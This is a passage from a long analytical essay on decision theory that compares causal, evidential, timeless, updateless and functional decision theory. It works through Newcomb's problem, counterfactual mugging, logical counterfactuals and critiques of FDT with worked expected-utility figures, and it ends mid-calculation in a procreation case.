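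The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had earlier defended cooperation in such games under the name *superrationality*. He argued that players who are all fully rational, and know this about one another, will reach the same answer because they face the same problem, so each should give the answer that is best if everybody gives it. Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of this idea. In TDT, an arrow in the graph replaces Hofstadter's assumption that the players are equally rational, and without that arrow there is no argument for cooperating. If the other prisoner decides by tossing a coin, for example, silence gets you 5.5 years in prison on average and confession 2.5, so a TDT agent confesses. It also confesses if the other prisoner is certain to confess, or certain to stay silent, whatever the agent's own computation outputs.

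### Choosing a policy in advance

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* asks you to imagine that you are a decision algorithm with access to your own source code. You receive an input X, which contains all your memories and perceptions, and must produce an output Y. In Dai's first version of updateless decision theory (UDT), you choose the best output for the input you received. In his later version, you choose a policy, which is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs.

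McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the revised version. Before looking at its input, the algorithm calculates the expected utility of every mapping f:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, H) × u(H)

The sum runs over possible courses of events H, and M(f, H) is the probability of H supposing that the algorithm implements f. The notation differs slightly from McAllister's. Let f\* be the mapping with the highest score. When the algorithm receives an input X, it returns f\*(X) without calculating expected utility again.

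Choosing whole policies helps when copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose two copies sit in separate rooms, with the number 1 on the wall of one room and 2 on the wall of the other. Each has to press button A or button B, and both win $10 if they press different buttons. A copy that evaluates A and B one at a time has no reason to prefer either. But if it compares policies, it finds that "A in room 1, B in room 2" wins $10 and "A in both rooms" wins nothing. "B in room 1, A in room 2" also wins $10, but the copies will break the tie in the same way because they run the same program.

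The drawback is the number of policies, which is kⁿ for k acts and n possible observations. Two acts and twenty possible observations already give more than a million.

UDT agrees with TDT about the three problems above if M reflects the same connections as the arrows in Yudkowsky's graphs. In Newcomb's problem you observe nothing useful before choosing, so there are only two policies to compare: taking one box, which is worth $990,000, and taking both, which is worth $11,000. With an exact twin, staying silent leads to 1 year in prison and confessing leads to 5. In the chewing-gum problem, M should give the gene the same probability under both policies, so the better policy is to chew.

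### Counterfactual mugging

The theories give different verdicts in a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*. A perfect predictor, usually called Omega, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

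There are two policies to compare, and before the toss their expected values are

pay when asked: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

refuse when asked: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

Once you know that the coin landed tails, the same two acts are worth

pay: −$100

refuse: $0

A UDT agent uses the first pair of figures and pays, while CDT and EDT agents use the second pair and refuse. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that CDT and EDT agents would both have agreed to pay if asked before the toss.

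Vladimir Nesov introduced the puzzle in March 2009, about five months before Dai's post, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov rules out most of the ordinary reasons for paying. You first hear of the game after the toss, so you had no chance to commit to paying, and you will never meet Omega again. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands tails in almost all parallel worlds, so you can't take comfort in its having landed heads in another one. The benefit of paying is purely counterfactual, and Nesov asks whether giving up $100 for it counts as winning.

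People's answers depend on how the puzzle is presented. According to LessWrong's page on it, Yudkowsky argues that most people would say yes if Omega often made such offers in everyday life. That would be a different problem, though, because paying now could help you later.

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega predicts correctly with probability R, whatever your policy, then paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × R × $10,000, and refusing is worth 0.5 × (1 − R) × $10,000. Paying is better when R is above 0.505, the same cutoff that the earlier formula for EDT in Newcomb's problem, 1/2 + s/(2L), gives for prizes of $100 and $10,000.

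### Updating and not updating

An agent updates on an observation by replacing the probability it gave each possibility beforehand with the probability given what it has seen. After tails, an agent that updates lowers the probability of heads from 50% to zero, so the $10,000 no longer affects its calculation. An updateless agent leaves both outcomes at 50% and uses the observation only to look up the action its policy assigns to it.

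As in the choice of sandwiches, an updateless agent can still respond to evidence. If nobody is predicting or copying you, the value of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ P(x) × V(f(x) | x)

where P(x) is the prior probability of observing x, and V(f(x) | x) is the expected utility, given x, of the act that f prescribes for it. Each term depends on what the policy prescribes for a single observation. You can therefore find the best policy by choosing the best act for each observation separately, and an agent that updates chooses in just this way.

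You can't choose what to do after heads and after tails separately in counterfactual mugging, because what you receive after heads depends on what your policy prescribes after tails. A policy of paying loses $100 after tails and gains $10,000 after heads.

TDT agents update on some things and not on others. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains that a TDT agent recalculates everything downstream of its output, even things it already knows, and leaves everything else as it found it. In counterfactual mugging, the coin is not downstream of anyone's decision, so a straightforward application of the procedure leaves it at tails and recommends refusing to pay. However, LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says that TDT's answer "seems undefined" except in repeated versions of the game, where it says CDT would also recommend paying.

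Yudkowsky found UDT "even stranger" than TDT. As he understood it in the 2009 post, an updateless agent gives every possible universe a weight that it never revises, and counts every instance of its computation that has received the same inputs. It might give weight even to universes that it could rule out by logic, such as one in which the third decimal digit of pi is 3 rather than 1.

### Functional decision theory

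Yudkowsky and Soares write EDT, CDT and FDT in a common form. Let a be an act, x what the agent has observed, and E[u | …] the expected utility given whatever stands after the bar. The term do(…) means setting a node by intervention. Each theory recommends the a that maximises one of these:

EDT: E[u | ACT = a, OBS = x]

CDT: E[u | do(ACT = a), OBS = x]

FDT: E[u | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here P is the agent's probability distribution and G is a graph of what depends on what. The expression FDT(P, G, x) names the node in the agent's own model that represents the output of the FDT algorithm when it runs on those inputs. This circularity is harmless because the agent needs a name for the output to consider its possible values, but doesn't need to know the actual value in advance.

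Schwarz says that under CDT you consider what might happen if you were to choose A, whereas under FDT you consider what would happen if A were the right choice according to FDT. The second supposition covers more than your own act, because if FDT recommended two-boxing, every follower of FDT who faced the problem would take both boxes, and a good predictor would have expected this.

The graph for FDT includes *subjunctive dependence*, of which causal dependence is a special case. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function when they both compute it, as two working calculators on opposite sides of the world do when both add 6,288 and 1,048. A scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris displays depends on it causally, and so subjunctively as well. But if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other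 in either sense. An FDT agent keeps fixed whatever does not subjunctively depend on its output. The agent has to be given the graph, because Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output.

The three formulas give the same answer if your act is correlated with other things only because it causes them. They can differ when someone predicts your act, or when your act and something you care about share a common cause.

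FDT's calculation in Newcomb's problem is the same as TDT's. For the medical cases, Yudkowsky and Soares work through a version of the smoking lesion in which the agent cannot tell what she wants. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion. Two decision functions might be controlling her, one for people who like smoking and one for people who don't. Let p be the probability that she has the lesion. Setting the first function's output to "smoke" does not change p, and it gains her $1,000 if that function is controlling her. The expected value of smoking is therefore p × $1,000 higher than that of not smoking, so she smokes.

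Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent, shows most clearly how FDT handles observations. The predictor, again 99% accurate, puts in the $1,000,000 only if it expects that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. You see that both are full. Taking both boxes now gets you $1,001,000 and leaving the $1,000 gets you $1,000,000, so CDT and EDT recommend taking both.

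An FDT agent has one node for its output on seeing full boxes and another for its output on seeing the million missing. It sets the first. Assume that it would take the $1,000 if the million were missing. Then

output "one box": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

output "both boxes": 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and it leaves the $1,000 behind. It can see the million, but when it considers taking both boxes it imagines a situation in which the million is probably not there. The formulas show how this happens. For CDT and EDT, "OBS = x" stands after the bar as a condition, so the observation changes the probabilities. For FDT, x appears only inside the name of the node, so the observation changes which node the agent sets and leaves the probabilities alone. A TDT agent also takes one box here, because what the box contains is downstream of its computation.

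In counterfactual mugging, the FDT agent sets the node that represents its output when asked for money. The coin still has a 50% chance of heads in P, so paying has an expected value of $4,950, and the agent pays.

FDT takes from TDT the idea of intervening on a computation in a graph, and like UDT it does not update. Yudkowsky and Soares list Yudkowsky's 2010 paper and Dai's 2009 post among several earlier works with similar ideas. The formula above chooses single acts, but they prefer a version that chooses policies, as the revised UDT does. They say this matters only in certain problems with several agents. That version still differs from UDT mainly in how it represents what depends on the agent's choice. FDT uses the graph G, while UDT uses the probabilities M(f, H), which could come from a graph or another source.

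The following table assumes reliable predictors, an exact twin, and an EDT agent that has not taken any craving for gum into account.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Chewing gum | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Chew | Confess | Refuse |
| EDT | One box | Don't chew | Stay silent | Refuse |
| TDT | One box | Chew | Stay silent | Unclear; refuse if the coin stays fixed |
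| UDT | One box | Chew | Stay silent | Pay |
| FDT | One box | Chew | Stay silent | Pay |

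## Checking that the theory is defined well enough to apply

If a decision theory is well defined, a one-boxer and a two-boxer who apply it to the same problem will reach the same verdict, even if one of them thinks the verdict is wrong. CDT passes this test in Newcomb's problem, because both agree that it recommends two-boxing.

FDT would pass too if someone supplied the graph, since both people would then do the same calculation. The hard part is agreeing on the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operator called "true", which is meant to adjust the agent's probabilities as if a given mathematical statement held. They don't know how to define this operator, so they give the agent a graph instead. Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares concede in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that a full version of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and a notion of similarity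 between algorithms. They leave both to future work because they think the theory's verdicts are clear in the cases they discuss.

### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would be true if a mathematical function gave an output other than its actual one. FDT relies on such claims because your decision function has only one output for a given input. If that output is "one box", then "the function outputs 'both boxes'" is false in the same way as "6,288 + 1,048 = 7,337".

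In ordinary logic, everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If a sum that equals 7,336 also equaled 7,337, subtracting 7,336 from both would give 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by a million would give 0 = 1,000,000, so an empty box would contain $1,000,000. Schwarz notes that mathematicians reason this way whenever they prove something by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime number, they suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing implies that the opaque box is empty and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square. Nobody could then calculate the expected utility of two-boxing.

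So the agent has to change one output and hold most other things fixed, but it's unclear which things. Suppose you will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and today you find $1,000 that you can simply take, with no predictor involved. If you hold fixed that your function will output "one box" tomorrow, taking the money leaves you $1,000 better off. But if changing today's output to "take the money" also changes tomorrow's to "two boxes", taking it is worth $12,000 ($1,000 today and an average of $11,000 tomorrow) and leaving it is worth $990,000, so you should leave it. This invented example illustrates a question that Schwarz raises about FDT in general. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably draw the graph that gives the sensible answer, but their definition doesn't explain why that graph is the right one.

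Defenders of FDT regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians readily reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent has an easier task than reasoning about impossibilities in general, because it mainly needs to know how other people's predictions would change. Both points are fair, but a mathematician who wonders about an open conjecture is asking what to expect if it turns out to be false. This is a question about evidence, which is not the kind of question an FDT agent is supposed to ask.

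### Can the probabilities still add up?

Schwarz also doubts that an agent who supposes something impossible still has coherent probabilities. Let S be the statement that the function outputs "both boxes", when in fact it outputs "one box". While the agent supposes S, its probability is 1. She presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic too, since otherwise she couldn't count her winnings. But arithmetic implies that S is false, and a statement can't be less probable than something that implies it. So

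P(S) = 1 and P(not S) = 1

although the two should add up to 1.

In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski answers part of this with *logical induction*, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved yet. It works like a betting market. A ticket pays $1 if a statement is true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. The traders are computer programs that try to exploit the prices, and the method sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. Before anyone has calculated some distant digit of pi, a ticket that pays if the digit is 7 should cost about ten cents. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires certainty about every logical truth from the start. With logical induction, an agent can be unsure what its own algorithm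 will output and can consider each possibility.

Demski admits that this doesn't yet produce the counterfactuals FDT needs. So far it gives only a probability *conditional* on the algorithm's output, which is closer to EDT and matches FDT only in some problems.

Kocurek also argues, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, that the rules of probability still hold when someone supposes an impossibility, because that person can be understood as temporarily giving the words a different meaning. The case is similar to that of intuitionist logicians, who reject the rule that "A or not A" is always true and mean something unusual by "not". You can still describe an intuitionist's beliefs with ordinary probabilities if you use your own "not" when you state the rules of probability and hers when you report what she believes.

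That removes the incoherence but doesn't settle which reinterpretation to use. Kocurek thinks which ones are reasonable depends on context, so the one-boxer and the two-boxer might still choose differently. Philosophers have several other theories of *counterpossibles*, which are conditionals with impossible antecedents. Some rank impossible worlds by their similarity to ours, and others add nodes for mathematical facts to causal graphs. Work on the logic of counterpossibles continues, for example in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). Kocurek agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that there is no established method for discovering which counterpossibles are true, as there is for causal relations.

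### Versions that avoid the problem

Kocurek also argues that most agents don't have to suppose anything impossible. There are eight planets. "If eight were nine" describes something impossible, but "if the number of planets were nine" describes a solar system with an extra planet. In the same way, "the algorithm I use" can refer to whichever algorithm you would have had. Supposing that it outputs "both boxes" then means supposing that you had a different algorithm, which is possible. Schwarz had similarly suggested supposing that you are the kind of agent who takes both boxes.

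On this reading, the theory is much better defined. If the agent is a machine, you can install another program, let the predictor inspect it, and see what goes into the box. A one-boxer and a two-boxer should agree about the result.

However, the reading doesn't help an agent that is certain which algorithm it runs and would stay certain whatever the output was. Kocurek thinks few people are like that, but an artificial agent with access to its source code might be. The reading also seems to lose some of the connections that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted. For example, two calculators built independently on opposite sides of the universe will agree about a sum, but replacing the program in one wouldn't affect the other.

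Demski offers a different solution for UDT. You can draw some decision problems as a one-player game tree that shows every chance event and move and marks the positions the player can't tell apart. UDT then recommends the policy with the highest expected utility over the whole tree. Everyone given the tree for counterfactual mugging will calculate that paying is worth $4,950. This passes the test, but only because whoever drew the tree has already decided what the prediction depends on. Demski says that the model doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about logic.

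### Why plain correlation leads back to EDT

One possible repair is to drop the counterfactuals and ask what you would expect if you learned that your algorithm outputs a particular act. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some functional decision theorists hope for such an evidential version. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a blog essay, explains why it would defeat the purpose.

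Barring accidents, you chew gum exactly when your algorithm outputs "chew". Learning the output therefore tells you as much about your genes as learning the act would, so FDT advises you to avoid gum, as EDT does. The only remaining difference is that FDT doesn't update on observations, so the essay calls the resulting theory "updateless EDT". In the medical cases, it gives the same verdict that FDT's defenders count against EDT.

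Counting only the correlations between your algorithm and *other algorithms* doesn't fully fix the theory. It would seem to restore the right answer in the gene case, since a gene isn't an algorithm. But the essay gives a counterexample with a lesion that is harmless in itself. An algorithm checks whether you have the lesion and, if you do, damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. Not smoking is now evidence about another algorithm's output, so the repaired theory recommends not smoking, although smoking still does you no harm.

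FDT therefore needs a measure of how closely two algorithms are connected that goes beyond the correlation between their outputs and ignores irrelevant similarities, such as a shared sense of humour. The essay doubts that such a measure exists and concludes that FDT gives no recommendation unless the predictor runs an exact simulation of you. The 99% track record in the standard calculation is a correlation, and a predictor who reads your genes could have the same record as one who models your reasoning. Someone who draws the graph for FDT has to decide which kind of predictor it is, and can't do so from the record alone.

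### When do two processes run the same algorithm?

Even when a predictor simulates you perfectly, it may be unclear whether it runs your algorithm. MacAskill describes two calculators that are identical except that the second, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the second calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm. If it means the opposite there, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which algorithm they are "really" running. If he is right, whether a predictor has run your algorithm also depends on how you interpret its symbols, and so does FDT's verdict.

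One commenter on MacAskill's essay replies that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a simple relabelling turns one into the other. If a simulation of you outputs "deux boîtes" whenever you output "two boxes", you can work out what follows from each of your choices without deciding whether the algorithms are strictly the same. This reply seems right, and it seems to resolve the minus-sign example.

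Relabelling creates the opposite danger, because with enough freedom you can map almost any process onto almost any other. MacAskill imagines that part of the US economy happens to match FDT's algorithm. An FDT agent would then have to consider how the economy would change if the agent took one box. A reader of the 2026 essay suggests the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation as a remedy. Chalmers says a system implements a computation only if its parts correspond to the computation's parts and would change in the right way for every possible input, including inputs that never occur. Very few accidental matches would meet that standard.

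A strict standard of this kind would exclude some predictors that Yudkowsky wanted FDT to include. These predictors take short cuts, as Gauss did when adding the numbers from 1 to 100, and a short cut doesn't have the same parts as the long calculation. A looser standard that compares only inputs and outputs would include them, but we would again have to decide how close a match has to be.

Demski grants that this is a "big challenge", but he thinks he needs facts about which computation is running for other purposes too, such as deciding whether an organism is suffering. This argument will persuade only people who already think that minds are computations.

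### Predictors who know only your nationality

Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and a predictor fills the opaque box for Scots and leaves it empty for the English. The predictor isn't running anything like your algorithm, so FDT apparently recommends two-boxing. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people also don't involve running anything like their algorithm. A predictor might go by your past behaviour, or might paint the transparent box your favourite colour, knowing you will struggle to leave it. If he is right, FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory.

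Several commenters reply that two-boxing is correct here, and that even EDT recommends it. Some invented numbers show when they are right. Let half the players be Scottish and half English, with 90% of Scots and 10% of the English taking one box. The predictor is then right 90% of the time, and EDT gives

| What you know about yourself | V(one box) | V(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Not your nationality | $900,000 | $101,000 |
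| You are Scottish | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You are English | $0 | $1,000 |

If you know your nationality, you can work out what is in the box, as in Neal's story about the philosophy student, and all three theories recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill's objection therefore needs a predictor who uses something you don't know about yourself. In that case EDT recommends taking one box and FDT recommends taking two. A defender of FDT can accept this, since your choice has no more influence on your nationality than on your genes. But then the ordinary argument for one-boxing, that one-boxers nearly always leave rich, can't support FDT.

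There is also a gap in the original problem, which doesn't mention how the predictor works. You can partly fill it by averaging over the possibilities. Let q be the probability that the predictor models your reasoning with 99% accuracy, and suppose that otherwise the prediction doesn't depend on your algorithm at all. For FDT, one-boxing is then better by

q × $979,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000

which is positive when q is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. With these prizes FDT recommends one-boxing unless you are almost sure that the predictor isn't modelling you. The formula does assume, however, that you can tell in principle what counts as modelling.

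Demski suggests that even a prediction based on nationality might depend slightly on your algorithm. Perhaps you take both boxes because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots also read as children. If your algorithm had a different output, theirs might too. If the predictor goes by the majority, that would change the prediction if 45% of Scots currently take one box, but not if 20% do. It is hard to see how anyone could check such a claim.

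He also shares some of MacAskill's unease and thinks FDT two-boxes more often than it should. From a designer's point of view, he is happy to treat such cases as further requirements for a theory of logical counterfactuals. This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but those cases could then no longer be used to test it.

### A small change that flips the verdict

MacAskill next objects that a tiny physical change would sometimes flip FDT's recommendation. In his first case, a lesion makes people inclined to take one box and also, by some blind process, causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. In his second case, someone examines the lesion, sees that it will make you take one box, and puts the money in the opaque box. MacAskill assumes that FDT's followers would now recommend one-boxing. But other cases fall between these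 two, because the examiner could be very simple or only half understand what they are doing, and the lesion could gradually become more complicated until it resembles a predictor.

Demski and others reply that verdicts change suddenly under every theory on which you maximise something. If you always choose the cheaper of two hotels and that hotel slowly raises its price, at some point you switch. The formula above switches in the same way at q = 1/980. This is harmless because the two acts are equally good at that point, so choosing the wrong one near it loses you almost nothing.

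This reply works when you are unsure what kind of process you are facing, or when dependence comes in degrees. If a process either implements your algorithm or doesn't, the advantage of one-boxing jumps straight from −$1,000 to $979,000, which is much odder than changing hotels. FDT needs the measure of similarity it lacks to avoid this jump.

One commenter, who had edited Levinstein and Soares's paper, rejects MacAskill's verdict on the example. The commenter argues that the lesion is still upstream of your decision when someone else looks at it, so FDT should recommend two-boxing in both versions. The commenter then asks, "are we making different graphs?" Apparently they were, and a well-defined theory should prevent two careful readers from reaching opposite verdicts on the same short example, as they did here.

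### Applying the test to CDT and EDT

CDT has gaps in its definition too. Suppose the opaque box in Newcomb's problem is empty. Schwarz thinks the natural answer to "What would you find if you took it alone?" is "nothing". But when the predictor is very reliable, people can also read the question so that the answer is "a million dollars, because the predictor would have foreseen it". Causal theorists have to exclude the second reading, and once they do, the standard versions of CDT agree about the problem.

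They don't always agree elsewhere. In a case called Death in Damascus, Death has predicted where you will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. You can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and you value your life at $1,000. Levinstein and Soares start with someone who is 90% confident of staying. For her,

U(stay) = 0.1 × $1,000 = $100

U(flee) = 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899

so fleeing looks better. But realising this makes her more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo, so staying begins to look better. Her opinion settles when she is 50.05% confident of staying, where both acts score $499.50. The philosopher James Joyce holds that CDT then permits either act. Frank Arntzenius holds that it tells her only what to believe and doesn't settle what she should do. Two causal theorists can therefore get different verdicts from CDT.

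EDT's verdict depends on which facts about yourself you include, as the table for Scots and English shows. Statisticians call this the *reference class* problem, where the reference class is the group whose frequencies you apply to yourself. The usual advice is to use everything you know, but few records cover people exactly like you. EDT also has trouble with an act you are certain you won't do. Yudkowsky and Soares treat probabilities conditional on such an act as undefined and don't consider the act. Schwarz objects that many probability theorists would define these probabilities.

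Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT also relies on impossible suppositions, since it imagines a different act while your decision function stays the same. Schwarz replies that a causal theorist who imagines you taking one box also imagines your decision function outputting "one box", and holds fixed only what your act doesn't cause. Demski once argued that physical counterfactuals must ultimately be mathematical ones, because physics is mathematics. Demski withdrew the argument after another commenter pointed out that you can define a causal counterfactual by changing the state of a physical system and then applying its laws.

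A better comparison is with CDT, which also takes its graph as given. But people who disagree about Newcomb's problem can test whether the choice affects the box by letting a coin override some players' choices after the prediction and seeing whether the contents change. There is no similar test for a function's output, because nobody can intervene on it. Demski wonders whether the difference is so clear. A robot that repeatedly played against an exact simulation of itself might easily conclude that it controlled the other player, though he adds that it would do so by accident rather than on principle.

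All three theories leave something open, but FDT leaves more of its core open. Versions of CDT give different answers in unstable cases like Death in Damascus. FDT is unclear whenever a predictor is neither an exact copy of you nor plainly unconnected with your reasoning, which is true of most predictors anyone might actually meet.

### What a representation theorem would add

Expected utility theory rests on *representation theorems* as well as intuitions about cases. Such a theorem starts from conditions on preferences that seem reasonable by themselves, such as that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. It then proves that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. A similar theorem for FDT would let people who disagree about Newcomb's problem examine its conditions one at a time, and would show which conditions FDT shares with CDT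 and which it rejects.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that Joyce's 1999 theorem already applies to FDT. The theorem covers both EDT and CDT because it describes how to value an act under a supposition without fixing the kind of supposition. In EDT you suppose that you learn of the act, and in CDT you suppose that you bring it about. Yudkowsky and Soares think FDT supplies a third kind of supposition.

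Schwarz doubts that Joyce's theorem applies to FDT, because two of the theorem's first requirements seem to fail. Your probabilities must stay coherent under the supposition, and when you evaluate an act, you must suppose that you do it. For example, a blackmailer might target only people he expects to pay and be right 99% of the time. To evaluate refusing, FDT has you suppose that your algorithm outputs "refuse". The blackmailer will then probably leave you alone, and you will have nothing to refuse. So the probability that you actually refuse is only 1% under that supposition, but Joyce's theorem requires 100%.

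Kocurek's reinterpretation might restore coherence. A defender could handle the blackmail case by evaluating the policy "refuse if blackmailed", which you can have whether or not anyone blackmails you. Someone would still have to prove Joyce's theorem for policies and for impossible suppositions. Even then, two people could accept every condition and draw different graphs, since the theorem leaves the choice of supposition open.

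## Testing the theory on cases that did not shape it

Yudkowsky and Soares built their theories to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and chewing the gum in the chewing-gum problem, so those two verdicts are weak evidence for the theories. A better test uses a case unlike either problem. The tester works out what the theory recommends and only then asks whether the recommendation is acceptable. Ideally, the people who answer don't know which theory their answer would help.

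### Nozick's demand

Nozick asked what difference between Newcomb's problem and the medical cases justifies treating them differently. Yudkowsky answered that resolving in advance how to act helps only in Newcomb's problem. This answer also has consequences for cases that Nozick never mentioned.

Yudkowsky tried it on a case of his own, Newcomb's Soda. Researchers give you one of two sodas at random. One gives you an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other an unconscious desire for vanilla. You then choose an ice cream. Anyone who drank the chocolate soda later receives $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. So for EDT

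V(chocolate) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

V(vanilla) = 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

which are the same figures as in Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor. But if you make up your mind before you drink the soda, your choice is no evidence about which one you will get. Chocolate is then worth $500,000 and vanilla $501,000. You gain nothing by resolving to eat chocolate, so on Yudkowsky's answer the case belongs with the chewing gum and you should eat vanilla.

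Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box and one took both. All four settled on vanilla, although one of the three first said chocolate. The sample is small and made up of friends of the person who proposed the theory. Still, their answers count against Nozick's rival explanation from 1993, that people weigh causal and evidential expected utility together. The stakes are the same in both problems, so any weighting that favours taking one box should also favour chocolate.

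A causal theorist can object that people who resolve early to one-box cause the million to be there, while people who one-box at the last minute merely find it there. Yudkowsky replies that both groups receive the same amount, because the predictor foresees both equally well. He admits that this "only thinly conceals the root of the disagreement", which is whether to judge a choice by what it causes or by how much the people who make it receive.

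### The tickle defence

The tickle defence, which lets EDT recommend gum to someone who has noticed her craving for it, doesn't help in Newcomb's Soda, where the desire is unconscious. But the philosopher Ellery Eells developed a version that doesn't depend on noticing a craving. You calculate expected utilities, find yourself leaning towards one act, treat that leaning as new evidence, and recalculate until nothing changes. Eells argued that by then you know enough about your own reasons that the act is no further evidence about anything it doesn't cause.

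Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, grants all this and argues that it rescues EDT only where the right act is dominant, as chewing gum is. In his Popcorn Problem, you are in a cinema and nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. You also believe that the screen flashes an advertisement, too briefly to notice, exactly when there is popcorn, and that you are unlikely to go to the counter unless the advertisement has influenced you. Sobel gives no exact figures, so suppose that you put the chance of popcorn at 1%, but at 95% if you go and 0.1% if you stay. Going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't. Staying is worth −5 if you miss some popcorn and 0 otherwise. Then

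V(go) = 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9

V(stay) = −0.001 × 5 ≈ 0

U(go) = 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 10 = −9.8

U(stay) = −0.01 × 5 = −0.05

Under EDT, you should go to the counter for popcorn that you are 99% sure isn't there. Eells's recalculations make this worse. As you lean towards going, you become more confident that you will go, and therefore that there is popcorn, until your decision to fetch it leaves you nearly certain that it is there.

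So EDT still has a problem, but the medical cases illustrate it poorly. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this about the smoking lesion. The agent in that story must not know her own desires. She must also be wrong about people like herself, because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. They call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

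### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, you are dying in the desert. A driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when you arrive. She can't make you pay, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000.

Once you are in the city, paying gains you nothing, so CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. Their followers know this about themselves in the desert and can't honestly promise to pay. Before the driver decides, the expected losses are

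pay on arrival: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

don't pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

and FDT recommends paying. Many people agree. However, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the most common view is that you should take both. In each, somebody gives you something worth $1,000,000 only if she predicts that you will then give up $1,000.

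They suggest that people answer differently because the desert makes death vivid and the boxes make the money vivid, or because cheating a person who has saved your life is wrong. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation deserve little trust. That seems fair, but then intuitions about the hitchhiker can't support FDT, just as intuitions about the boxes can't refute it. If the moral explanation is right, the hitchhiker isn't a problem for CDT, since a CDT agent who cares enough about keeping her word will pay. A better test would replace the driver with an unmanned vehicle that burns the money.

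### Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a blackmailer who knows a secret that would damage both of you. She has written a program that will publish it, costing you $1,000,000, unless you pay her $1,000. She runs the program only if she predicts that you will pay. When you receive her letter, the program is already running, so CDT and EDT recommend paying.

Let e be the probability that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. People who would pay always get blackmailed and lose $1,000. People who would refuse lose e × $1,000,000 on average, so FDT recommends refusing when e is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, for example, refusing costs $900 on average. An FDT agent who receives the letter then refuses, though she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that her secret will come out. (Yudkowsky and Soares say she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, which must be a misprint, since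 that is below the cutoff.)

Schwarz lowers the price to one dollar and stipulates that you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone. He thinks it would be "insane" not to pay, because you can no longer avoid being blackmailed. But FDT also recommends paying in more cases when the price is lower. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer wants $1, FDT recommends refusing only if she misjudges fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse.

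Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about this case from neutral premises. He adds that someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission would refuse under CDT as well. Anyone who relies on an intuition about blackmail therefore has to check that it isn't about pride.

### Procreation

Schwarz's next case is harder on FDT. You are wondering whether to have a child, and you know that it would make you miserable, though you would still much prefer a miserable life to never having existed. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Say that a happy life is worth 100 to you, a miserable one 60 and non-existence 0, and that your father's choice matches FDT's output with probability 0.9. (The numbers are invented.) FDT then gives

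output "have a child": 0.9 × 60 = 54

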